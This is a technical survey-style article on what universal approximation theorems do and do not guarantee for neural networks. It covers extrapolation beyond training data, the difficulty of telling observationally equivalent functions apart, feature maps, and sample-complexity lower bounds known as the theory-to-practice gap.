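Many familiar functions cannot be uniformly approximated over the whole real line. Van Nuland gives sin x and eˣ as examples, unless the activation function is specially tailored to them, as a sine activation is to sin x. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many pieces, so it is a straight line beyond its last bend. If the line slopes, its distance from sin x grows without limit. If it is flat, the network does no better than the zero function, because sin x keeps returning to both 1 and −1 and the maximum error is therefore at least 1. A tanh network levels off at both ends, so its maximum error is also at least 1. The function eˣ outgrows any straight line, so the error of either network grows without limit.

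For tanh and other bounded activation functions with different limits at −∞ and +∞, van Nuland identifies the functions that networks can approximate on the entire input space. With one input, these are the continuous functions that have finite limits at −∞ and +∞. With more inputs, they depend on the number of layers. One example is a smooth version of logical AND, the product s(x) · s(y), where s is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for inputs above 1. Networks with two hidden layers can approximate it as closely as desired, but every network with one hidden layer is wrong by at least ¼ somewhere.

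The proof compares pairs of points far from the origin in opposite directions. A unit is near its left limit at one point and near its right limit at the other, so its two outputs have the same sum for almost every direction. The same is true of any weighted sum of units. For AND, the two outputs sum to 1 when x and y have the same sign and to 0 when they have opposite signs. A constant sum must differ from one of these values by at least ½, so the error is at least ¼ at one of the two points in some pair.

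Van Nuland remarks that, in theory, this stronger kind of approximation allows one to train a network to a precision that holds for all inputs. But this would require information about the target everywhere. If the target vanishes at infinity, adding a bump of height 1,000 far from the data gives another function that vanishes at infinity, and a network can closely approximate that function too.

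### One region with data and one without

The bump example generalises. Let A and B be disjoint compact sets, with all the training data in A. Choose any continuous function u on A and any continuous function v on B.

The disjoint compact sets A and B are a positive distance apart, so the function that equals u on A and v on B is continuous on their union. The Tietze extension theorem extends it to a continuous function on the whole space. Because the union is compact, the universal approximation theorem gives a single network that is within ε of u everywhere in A and within ε of v everywhere in B.

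*The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) likewise combines an extension theorem with universal approximation to show that, for any labelled dataset, some network can recover the labels. If u and v are constants, the result is Cybenko's observation that networks can separate disjoint compact sets with any desired precision.

The gap between the regions is essential. Hornik gives the example of a function that is 0 on the open interval (−1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). The intervals share no point, but they come arbitrarily close to each other at zero. A continuous function cannot be near 0 just to the left of zero and near 1 just to the right, so its largest error is at least ½. A narrow gap also requires a steep slope. To change from 1 to 1,000 over a gap of width 0.1, a network needs an average slope of 9,990.

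The construction is simple for ReLU networks. Let A be [0, 1] and B be [2, 3], and add one unit, a · ReLU(x − 1), to the five-unit network for x². The new unit is zero on all of A, so the training loss does not depend on a. But the output at x = 2 is 2.8 + a, which equals the correct value, 4, if a = 1.2 and equals 1,000 if a = 997.2. More units with bends between 1 and 3 can approximate any continuous curve on B.

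Universality makes missing data a worse problem. In a small class of functions, such as the quadratics, exact data from region A also determine the function on region B, where there are no data, though not always correctly. Networks of unlimited size can fit any continuous target on A, but for the same reason a perfect fit on A does not constrain the network's values on B.

Lack of capacity therefore does not cause the errors on B. The theorem also guarantees a network that is close to the target on both regions, since v can be the target itself. Hornik's averaged version gives the same result for two distributions. If μ is an equal mixture of a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, some network has a root mean squared error below ε under μ, and hence below 1.42ε under both P and Q. This network exists even if no data from Q is available, but networks with large errors on Q can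 have a training loss just as low.

Two objections limit how far this derivation applies to real networks. First, real networks have a fixed size, and no fixed architecture contains a good approximation to every function. Fixed size constrains the function less than it might seem, because one spare unit was enough to move the output at 2 to any value. Limiting the weights constrains it more, because that limits how far the function can move across the gap. Second, the derivation is about which functions a class contains, and training may well rarely arrive at the strange ones. Even then, as with the ridge penalty, the choice of one continuation over another would not rest on evidence about the target on B.

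### Existence, training and inference

Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning". They ask which functions a network could compute if its weights could be chosen freely. More than thirty years later, Makridakis describes most approximation results as existential, meaning they guarantee that a network with the required accuracy exists but provide little information about how to construct or train it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a good predictor may be computationally irrelevant if no algorithm can find it, and that fitting the training sample may reveal little about future performance.

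The *Notebooks* entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024) arranges five claims about a function class and a target function as a ladder. The lowest rung is that the class contains the target exactly. The second, where universal approximation theorems belong, is that the class contains arbitrarily close approximations to the target. The third is that the target minimises the expected loss, and the fourth is that the functions with the lowest loss on finite samples converge to the target as the samples grow. The top rung is that gradient descent, the method used in practice, produces estimates that converge to the target.

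Gradient descent can fail even when a perfect network exists, as it does for the tanh unit with both weights at zero. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained networks on functions for which there are strong approximation theorems. The networks performed relatively poorly compared with the best existing methods for smooth functions, which use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a function from few measurements. Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable training strategy can close this gap between theory and practice, but its guarantee is only as good as that of the existing methods.

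*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that accurate and stable networks exist for many simple classification problems, but that any procedure that trains ReLU networks with a fixed architecture on these problems produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. A network is stable if tiny changes to the input do not change the label. The paper also constructs cases in which networks with nearly the lowest possible loss exist, but no randomised algorithm can compute one with probability above ½.

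*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a certain shallow network. The theorem concerns computing the weights, and the paper notes that it does not rule out approximating the network as a function. Very different weights can give the same function, so an algorithm that cannot find the best weights may still find a good function.

Greedy algorithms that build a network one neuron at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error, date from the early 1990s. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) reviews this work and more recent theories that combine an approximation guarantee with an explicit training procedure.

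Even a perfect optimiser would have only finitely many samples to learn from. In *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove that some functions can be approximated with few weights but need many samples to learn. Hornik and colleagues attributed failures in applications to inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and output. They did not list gaps in the training data's coverage of the domain, unless those count as inadequate learning.

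To address learning, Hornik and colleagues pointed to the method of sieves, a statistical technique in which the number of hidden units grows with the number of training examples, slowly enough to avoid overfitting. Under suitable conditions, the estimated function then converges to the target. Such a result can support claims about trained networks, but only in regions where the data have nonzero probability.

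### Interpolation within the data

Universal approximation theorems do not involve training data, so they cannot guarantee anything about the networks that training produces, even within the support of that data. People often credit the theorems with more than they prove. For example, *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) begins by stating that the theorem guarantees that networks are "exceptional interpolators within the support of their training data". The wording of the original papers may have encouraged this mistake. The abstract of Hornik's paper states that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the proofs do not involve learning.

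The two-region derivation gives a counterexample. Let A be a set of 100 training inputs in [0, 1], which is compact because it is finite. Remove an interval of width 0.0001 around each input, and let B be what remains, about 99 percent of [0, 1]. The theorem then provides a network that is within ε of x² at every training input but within ε of 1,000 everywhere on B, even though x² is at most 1 there.

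*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes uniform approximation, which means getting close to a function throughout a compact set, from interpolation in the narrow sense, which means passing exactly through finitely many points. A network with as many neurons as data points is always large enough to interpolate them, but it may still be inaccurate between them.

Trained networks often interpolate well. In one experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, a tanh network with five hidden layers learned sin x from noiseless data on [−π, π] with a relative error of about 0.3 percent on that interval. The theorem implies that a large enough network can reach this accuracy, but not that training will achieve it.

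An actual guarantee needs assumptions about the data and the learned function. Suppose the target and the network both have slopes no steeper than 1 and agree at training inputs spaced 0.1 apart. Their difference can then change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and it is zero at both ends of every gap, so it never exceeds 0.1 in between. Halving the spacing halves this bound. The useless network on B violates the slope assumption, since it must climb from nearly 0 to 1,000 within 0.00005 of a training input.

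## Functions that the training data cannot tell apart

A limit on slopes keeps two functions close between training inputs, but it restricts them much less outside the training range. Two smooth functions with short formulas can be nearly equal throughout that range and diverge quickly outside it. The training data then contain very little evidence about which function is right.

### Observational equivalence

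Aguilar and colleagues call two functions observationally equivalent if their L²(P) distance is at most a stated tolerance ε. This distance depends on P, so collecting data from a wider range can make equivalent functions distinguishable.

Their main example pairs sin x with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

which has the same value and the same first nine derivatives as sin x at zero. On [−π, π] the two functions differ by at most about 0.007, but the gap then grows roughly like the eleventh power of x, before the growth slows to the ninth.

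| x | sin x | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

If P is uniform on [−π, π], the L²(P) distance between them is about 0.0015. On [π, 3π], their root mean squared difference is about 230, more than 100,000 times as large.

### A limit on every test

Suppose that one of two known functions, f₁ or f₂, produced the data, and that each output contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes the n samples and names one of the functions. A rule that always names f₁ is right whenever f₁ is the truth and wrong whenever f₂ is, so the fair measure of a test is the lower of its two success rates. Aguilar and colleagues prove that this rate is at most

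Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where ε is the tolerance and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The proof treats the n outputs as a single point in n-dimensional space. The point scatters around (f₁(x₁), …, f₁(xₙ)) if f₁ is the true function and around (f₂(x₁), …, f₂(xₙ)) if f₂ is. These two centres are a distance S apart. The best test is to choose the function whose centre is nearer, which fails only if the noise moves the point more than S/2 towards the other centre. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, so the test is right with probability Φ(S/2σ). Averaged over random inputs, S² is n times the squared L²(P) distance between f₁ and f₂, so it is at most nε². Because Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², the average success rate is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

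For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit on the success rate is 69 percent with 100 samples, 94 percent with 1,000, and almost exactly 100 percent with 10,000. The number of samples needed for a given success rate is proportional to (σ/ε)². Telling sin x from T(x) with 95 percent reliability at the same noise level takes about 50,000 samples from [−π, π]. With 100 samples, no test can do better than 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

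The limit applies to every method that uses only these samples, including comparing training losses and cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to most of the data and scores it on the rest. It matters only while √n · ε is small compared with σ. Observationally equivalent functions are hard to distinguish, but enough data from the same range will usually separate them.

### Data just past the boundary

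A few samples from outside the range can do far more to distinguish f₁ from f₂. Suppose the gap between the two functions outside the range is at least r times the distance from the boundary. Then the root mean squared gap over a strip of width δ starting at the boundary is at least rδ/√3, which reaches ε when δ = √3 · ε/r.

For sin x and T(x), with σ = 0.1 as before, moving the 100 samples to a strip of width 0.5 just past π raises the best possible success rate from 53 to 83 percent. A strip of width 1 raises it to 99.9 percent.

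Aguilar and colleagues tried this on a harder problem, where they first had to fit the candidate models. They drew 200 slightly noisy samples of sin x from [−π, 0] and fitted four models by least squares: a combination of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degrees 7 and 9, and a straight line. Using cross-validation, they selected the sine and cosine model in 81 percent of 300 runs and a polynomial in the rest. When they scored the models on 100 further samples from [0, π], they selected the sine and cosine model every time.

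That second interval was as wide as the first, so they repeated the experiment with narrower strips. The formula √3 · ε/r gives a width of 0.017, but with a strip 0.02 wide, the choice was right in only 57 to 69 percent of runs. The formula ensures that there is a gap, but a few noisy samples may not be enough to detect it. The narrowest strip they tried that beat cross-validation was 0.16 wide, or 5 percent of the training interval. Reaching 99 percent accuracy took a strip about 20 percent as wide as the training interval.

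The comparison with cross-validation is a little unfair, because the strip requires new labelled data from outside the training range. A strip also rules out only candidates that differ from the target function inside it. A function that follows sin x up to 2π and then levels off would pass any check between π and π + 1.

### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point. If a function is analytic on the whole real line, its values on any one interval determine it everywhere, at least in principle. Polynomials, sin x and tanh x are all analytic on the real line. Sums and compositions of them are too, so every tanh network is analytic.

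If two analytic functions agree exactly on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. Their difference is zero on the interval, so all its derivatives are zero at the endpoint. Its Taylor series there is therefore zero, so the functions also agree a little past the endpoint. Repeating this step extends the agreement to the whole line.

Two ReLU networks can agree on [0, 1] and differ beyond it, as the previous section showed with the unit a · ReLU(x − 1). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) identifies a favourable case, where the target is piecewise linear and all its bends lie inside the training region. A ReLU network that fits the target in that region is then correct at any distance from it, unless a unit not needed for the fit adds a bend outside the region.

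*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that, for a tanh network of a given architecture, exact outputs on a suitable finite set of inputs from any open region determine which function the network computes. Under some conditions on the weights, the function also determines the weights, up to reordering units and changing signs. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) attributes this second result to Charles Fefferman.

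No tanh network fits sin x perfectly on [−π, π], because a network that matched sin x exactly on an interval would match it everywhere, and every tanh network levels off at both ends. A perfect fit therefore cannot be used to argue that a tanh network must continue the wave. For the same reason, sin x and T(x) cannot coincide on any interval, so the small gap between them is unavoidable.

Approximate agreement guarantees nothing of this kind. Take any tanh network and add

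500 · [1 + tanh(25(x − 2))].

This changes the output by less than 10⁻¹⁸ on [0, 1], a difference that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away when the output is around 1. At x = 2, it changes the output by 500.

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that knowing an analytic function to within ε on one set, for any ε > 0, implies "no bounds whatsoever" on its value at a point z outside that set. A bound is possible if the function is also known to stay below a fixed size throughout a region of the complex plane that contains both the set and z. The error at z is then at most ε to the power α(z), where α(z) lies between 0 and 1, so d correct digits in the data leave α(z) · d correct digits at z.

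The extra assumption is demanding. The function tanh(wx + b) becomes infinite at complex inputs only π/(2|w|) from the real line, which is 0.06 for the unit with w = 25, so large weights leave very little room for such a region. Accuracy can also fall quickly with distance from the data. In one of Trefethen's examples, with data on the short end of a long strip of width 2, getting 3 correct digits at a distance of 2π requires data accurate to 45,000 digits.

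Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study extrapolation from evenly spaced samples on [−1, 1]. For 1/(1 + x²), samples with nearly 16 correct digits give an extrapolation with between 4 and 5 correct digits at x = 1.2, ignoring constant factors, and none at x = 1.414. The function is smooth at both points, but it becomes infinite at the complex inputs i and −i, which limits how far it can be extrapolated. They prove that no method, linear or nonlinear, can do substantially better in general.

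Numerical continuation often works better in practice than in these worst cases. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) calls this success surprising given the bounds. Trefethen attributes it to smoothness assumptions that people add, often without stating them.

### The sine experiment

How a trained network behaves beyond its training data is a separate question from which functions the data permit. Aguilar and colleagues trained the tanh network from the previous section on 128 exact values of sin x on [−π, π]. Its error was about 0.3 percent on that interval and 155.9 percent on [π, 3π]. They measured error as the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the target, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100 percent.

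They then gave a network with the same hidden layers the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x. This is a feature map, a fixed transformation applied to the input before it reaches the network. The error on the training interval was again 0.3 percent, and the error on [π, 3π] was the same.

The map sends x and x + 2π to the same point on a circle, so every test input lands on a point that the training interval already covers, and the network no longer has to extrapolate. The task also becomes much easier, because the first of the two new inputs is the answer.

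The same change also helped three models without retraining. TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, reads a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones. TimesFM is a pretrained model that forecasts time series. The third, SINDy, is a method that searches for a short formula, in this case among polynomials of its inputs up to degree 9, rather than a network.

| Model | Error on [π, 3π] given x | Error given sin x and cos x |
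|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| SINDy | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

TimesFM did fairly well even without the feature map, but probably because it is biased toward waves. When it was given values of the polynomial T(x) instead, its forecast was within 9.5 percent of the sine and missed the polynomial by 99.8 percent. SINDy has the opposite bias. Given x alone, it continued T(x) perfectly and sin x very badly.

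The sine data contain no noise, so the limit on tests does not apply to this experiment. One exact value near π is enough to distinguish sin x from T(x), and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the two functions are fully identifiable here. The failure must therefore come from the models. The tanh network's predictions matched neither function, since they missed the polynomial by 100.6 percent as well. When the network was trained on T(x) instead of sin x, its two errors were nearly the same.

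The network's fit was also too rough to distinguish the two candidates. Its error of 0.3 percent on the training interval corresponds to about 0.002 per prediction, roughly three times the average gap between the candidates there. Even exact data at 128 points are consistent with infinitely many functions, including some that level off just past π. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) had already reported that tanh and ReLU networks fit samples of sin x but do not continue the wave outside the sampled range.

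### A power law and an exponential

A second experiment used x² and 4ˣ⁻¹, which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.25 between those points. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4ˣ⁻¹ is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 samples from [1, 2] with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and tested on [2, 10].

Here the outputs were transformed too, as the feature map transforms the inputs. A straight-line fit of log y against log x can represent any power law, and one of log y against x can represent any exponential.

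| Source of the data | Error assuming a power law | Error assuming an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 3.2% | over 9,999% |
| 4ˣ⁻¹ | 99.8% | 12.8% |

An exponential fitted to data from x² came within 13.5 percent of 4ˣ⁻¹ on [2, 10], and a power law fitted to data from 4ˣ⁻¹ came within 5.6 percent of x². The assumed form largely determined the continuation, whichever function had produced the data.

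The data did contain evidence about which function was right, however. The L²(P) distance between the two functions is about 0.19, and for 150 samples with this much noise, the limit on how well a test can tell them apart is practically 1. Someone who knew that the answer was one of these two exact functions could almost always pick the right one. The two families of functions are closer, because the fit can adjust its coefficients, but the wrong family still had about three times the error of the right one on the training interval.

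The more flexible models still had large errors after the correct transformation. On data from x², with both variables converted to logarithms, the error was 83.3 percent for the tanh network, 85.4 percent for TabPFN and 28.3 percent for TimesFM. Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves the test inputs outside the training range, with training inputs in [0, 0.69] and test inputs in [0.69, 2.30]. A model must therefore still extend a straight line beyond the training data, and only the straight-line fit was certain to do so.

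### No-free-lunch theorems

The claim that data alone cannot justify a prediction is much older than these experiments. In machine learning it often appears as a no-free-lunch theorem, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The training data show whether six of the eight possible kinds are tasty, which leaves four ways to label the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Its average accuracy across the four labelings is therefore 50 percent.

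The average treats all four labellings as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do better than others if simpler labellings get more weight. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that this structure suits the biases of neural networks.

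The limit on tests concerns just two functions, both smooth and simple, rather than an average over all problems. It weakens as samples accumulate, whereas the no-free-lunch average stays at 50 percent for any incomplete set of bowls. Aguilar and colleagues note that the remedies also differ. Assuming smoothness avoids the no-free-lunch theorem but does not distinguish sin x from T(x). Data from just past the boundary do distinguish them, though the theorem still applies to the inputs that remain unseen.

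A strong enough preference for simplicity could still determine which candidate a network learns, but the choice would then come from the preference rather than the data. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proposes to prefer functions that satisfy simpler differential equations. That would plausibly favour sin x, which satisfies y″ = −y, over a polynomial with five terms. It would help less in choosing between x² and 4ˣ⁻¹, which both satisfy simple equations, xy′ = 2y and y′ = (ln 4)y.

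### The Rashomon set

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". The Rashomon set is the collection of such models. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models in a class whose error on a dataset is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's error.

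Observational equivalence compares two functions with each other, whereas the Rashomon set compares each model's error with a threshold. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time both belong to the set, but if they make their mistakes on different inputs, they disagree on up to 20 percent of the data and are not observationally equivalent at any small tolerance. These disagreements can occur in the middle of the training distribution. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) studies such conflicts, which can affect people whose applications one model accepts and another rejects.

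Functions that are close in L²(P) distance also have similar losses. If the distance is at most ε, the square roots of their squared-error losses differ by at most ε. Observationally equivalent functions that fit well are therefore all in the Rashomon set, and they disagree mainly where P has little or no probability.

### Whether a feature map solves the problem

The pair (sin x, cos x) reduced the network's error by a factor of about 500, but choosing it required knowing that the target repeats every 2π. Aguilar and colleagues tested the effect of getting this period slightly wrong. In a task with two angles as inputs, they shifted the test inputs by one full turn. The root mean squared error was 0.008 with the exact map and 0.554 with no map. With a map whose frequency was 10 percent too low, the error was 0.258, although this map fitted the training range at least as well as the exact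 one.

A network given incomplete knowledge can have a larger error than one given none. With four angles and a target that included the product of their sines, the error was 0.35 without the map and between 0.50 and 0.60 when the map was applied to one, two or three of the angles.

Networks might instead learn the right transformation, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In a version of the task with one angle, a network with adjustable frequencies had an error of 0.74, compared with 0.95 for the plain network and 0.004 for the exact map. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) tested "snake" units, whose activation function includes a sine wave, and found that training often drove the frequency as high as it would go instead of to the right value.

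The same problem occurred in sequence models. Aguilar and colleagues trained transformers and two other architectures to predict labels that repeat after a fixed number of positions. When the models received a sine and cosine with exactly that period, their error on later positions was at most 0.2 percent. When they received the standard sinusoidal position encoding, which uses other periods, their error was about 98 to 99 percent, almost the same as guessing.

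The required knowledge is sometimes quite general. To predict how long planets take to orbit their stars, Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets with small orbits and tested them on 481 with larger ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of orbit size and stellar mass had an error of 3.8 percent, while a neural network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 79 percent. Taking logarithms assumes a power law but not specific exponents. The exponents estimated from the data were 1.493 and −0.493, close to the 1.5 and −0.5 in Kepler's third law.

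The map also does not always have to be physically correct. For microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, a correction based on how dyes absorb light raised a classifier's score at a new hospital from 0.75 to 0.98. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. Standardising the colours of each image, without modelling the dyes, did just as well.

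Choosing a feature map therefore still requires prior knowledge, but the map can make the problem much smaller. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning algorithms normally depend on such choices. Most standard methods take both data and a model chosen by the user, and good performance can be guaranteed only relative to that model. The training data cannot show that a map is right outside their range, although a strip of new data there can show that it is bad.

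A network with the exact map still needs enough training data. When the target was the product of the sines of six angles, this network did worse than a constant prediction after training on 729 samples. It explained about 70 percent of the variation in the shifted test set with 4,096 samples and 99 percent with 15,625.

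## How many samples it takes to pin down a network

The number of weights that suffice to represent a function can differ greatly from the number of samples an algorithm needs to recover it. For neural networks, this difference is known as the theory-to-practice gap. The product of six sines is a short formula, but a network with exactly the right feature map still needed thousands of samples to learn it. For some functions, the two numbers are equal. A polynomial of degree 9 in one variable has ten coefficients, and its exact values at any ten points determine them all.

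### Rates in weights and rates in samples

Adcock and Dexter observed the gap in experiments and named it, and Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that it exists (*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, 2021). Let n be the number of nonzero weights in a network and m the number of samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender consider the class of functions on the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ that, for every n, ReLU networks with n weights can approximate with a uniform error of at most n^(−α). The rate α measures how quickly this bound shrinks as weights are added. If α = 2, using ten times as many weights makes the bound 100 times smaller.

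These are quantitative existence theorems, but an algorithm has only the function's values at m points. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that, in uniform distance, the best error any algorithm can guarantee for the entire class falls no faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. With 15 inputs, halving the error therefore takes about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many samples. If the class includes networks of unlimited depth, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than any power of m. The error would fall as m^(−α) if about n samples were enough to determine n weights. Limiting the size of the weights does not remove the gap from that rate, and neither does weight decay.

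Average distances are more forgiving. The Lᵖ distance between two functions is the p-th root of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ, with inputs drawn uniformly from the cube. For p = 2 this is the L²(P) distance with a uniform P. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest differences, and p = ∞ stands for the uniform distance. For p = 2, the 2021 results left open a rate as high as 3/2. In 2025, Grohs and colleagues proved a sharper bound that covers every p:

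best rate in samples ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋),

where ℓ is the largest number of layers allowed, at least 3, and the brackets mean rounding down. The last fraction is always below 1, so the rate stays below 1/p + 1/d however large α is. For p = 2 and 15 inputs this is 0.57, and halving the error takes at least about 3.4 times as many samples. That is close to the rate of ½ at which the average of a random sample approaches the true mean. Nobody knows whether the bound can be tightened further.

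Grohs and colleagues extend the result to networks whose input is a function, such as those that predict the solution of a differential equation from its starting state. For these networks, which in effect have infinitely many inputs, the rate is at most 1/p, and it is zero in uniform distance.

### A bump between the samples

The proof places a bump in a region that contains no samples. Suppose the algorithm has taken m samples from the d-dimensional unit cube, and centre a small cube with sides of length ½ · m^(−1/d) on each of them. Each small cube has volume 1/(2ᵈ · m), so together they fill at most 1/2ᵈ of the unit cube, which is never more than half. A point y chosen uniformly at random from the unit cube therefore has at least a 50% chance of lying outside all of them. When it does, a cube of the same size centred on y contains no samples. These empty cubes are large when d is large.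 With a million samples and 15 inputs, their sides are about 0.2 long, a fifth of each input's range.

A small network can fill the empty cell with a bump. For each input xⱼ, three ReLU units produce a hat function hⱼ that is 1 at yⱼ and falls to 0 at the edges of the cell. One more unit combines the hats:

bump(x) = ReLU(h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d) − (d − 1)).

At the centre of the cell every hat equals 1, so the bump does too. Outside the cell at least one hat is zero, so the sum is at most d − 1 and the bump is exactly zero. With 15 inputs, building the bump takes 46 units.

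Let f be this bump, scaled down if the class only allows lower ones. The functions f and −f are both zero at every sample, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both. The distance between f and −f is twice the size of f, so the algorithm's error must be at least the size of f for at least one of them.

Choosing each sample point based on the values seen so far does not help. Every value has been zero, so the algorithm picks the same points as it would for the zero function, and the bump can be placed in a gap between them. Random sampling does not help either, because if the bump's position and sign are also random, the samples miss it at least half the time. Grohs and Voigtlaender used combinations of many bumps, and Grohs and colleagues obtained their sharper bound from a single bump placed at random.

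Both terms of the rate come from the size of the bump. The cell has a volume of order 1/m, so a bump of height 1 has an Lᵖ size of order m^(−1/p). The other term comes from a limit on the bump's height. To belong to the class, f must be easy to approximate with small networks whose weights are at most 1, and such networks cannot be very steep, so a narrow bump must be low. Its permitted height shrinks as m to the power −(1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋). It shrinks more slowly if deeper networks are allowed, because they can produce steep slopes at a smaller size.

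Polynomials avoid this problem because a polynomial of degree below m in one variable that is zero at m points is zero everywhere. Functions whose derivatives are bounded up to order s can have bumps between samples, but a bump of width h can only be about hˢ high. The best rate in uniform distance is then s/d. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that polynomial approximation guarantees no better rate for such functions, so there is no gap. The number of samples needed can still be large. With s = 1 and 15 inputs, halving the error still takes 32,768 times as many samples.

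### An explicit count

A rate describes how the error falls as m grows, not how many samples a given accuracy takes. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, supply actual numbers. Suppose the target could be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units, and no weight or bias larger than c in size. Guaranteeing a uniform error of 1/1024 then takes

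m ≥ 2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is 2¹²⁰ · 45⁷⁵, or about 10¹⁶⁰, while a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰. The network itself has only about 11,000 weights and biases.

Their general theorem also covers stricter limits on the weights. These are the minimum numbers of samples for c = 2, L = 7 and an error of 1/1024:

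| Inputs | Every weight at most 2 in size | Squared weights in each layer sum to at most 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 171 |
| 3 | 3 × 10²¹ | 184,000 |
| 15 | 10¹⁶⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

Much of the 10¹⁶⁰ comes from the scale of the functions rather than the difficulty of finding bumps. Seven layers of 45 units with weights up to 2 can produce enormous outputs. By the same theorem, the worst error after a single sample is at least 46 million, so 1/1024 is an extremely strict tolerance. But even reducing the worst error to 1 percent of 46 million would take at least 100¹⁵ = 10³⁰ samples.

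The stricter limit in the last column greatly reduces the number of samples required, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 15 inputs, the bound applies only at tolerances below about 0.01, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong regularisation the exponential growth appears only at very small errors. They also prove that an algorithm can always succeed by dividing the cube into small cells and treating the function as constant on each, because limiting the weights also limits the function's slopes. For the bottom right entry, this method needs up to about 10⁸⁶ samples, so the true requirement lies between 7 × 10¹⁵ and about 10⁸⁶. They suspect that both bounds can be improved.

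### Average errors and typical targets

A small average error requires only polynomially many samples. Berner and colleagues cite a standard result that reaching a mean squared error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to D/ε², where D measures the flexibility of the class. For ReLU networks, D grows polynomially with the numbers of weights and layers. The result assumes that the algorithm finds the network with the lowest training loss, which may take far too much computation. Hidden bumps are consistent with this result because a bump in a cell of volume 1/m adds at most its squared height divided by m to the mean squared error.

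The lower bounds also describe only the worst case in each class of targets. They guarantee that every algorithm does badly on at least one target, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether such targets are typical. To look for evidence, they trained networks to imitate 40 networks with random weights, using one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. Over 8,640 runs, the largest errors were clearly worse than the average ones, and with one input the largest errors seemed to stop improving as samples were added. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the mean error 0.00024, because the target had spikes between the samples. Random networks can therefore contain spikes that the samples miss, although these were small.

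Another of their examples shows a similar error with a different cause. A network trained on 1,000 samples of the curve log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) had a mean error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as much. The faster wave repeats about eight times on an interval of length 1, so each repetition gets about 125 samples. Joining neighbouring samples with straight lines would typically keep the largest error to about 0.02. The samples therefore contained enough information to do much better, and the large error came from the training.

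Adcock and Dexter saw the same kind of failure. One of their networks, with 20 hidden layers of 200 units, fitted noiseless samples of a smooth curve to a training loss of 5 × 10⁻⁷, but its output had a spike near x = 0.2334. The output of a network with 800 units per layer had several spikes.

They also compared networks with compressed sensing on functions of eight inputs, using at most about a thousand samples. On a very smooth function, compressed sensing reached nearly eight correct digits, while the networks never got beyond three. On a less smooth function, the best networks had about a fifth of the error of compressed sensing. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane, compressed sensing failed to converge when the function had two or more inputs, and the networks reached at most two correct digits.

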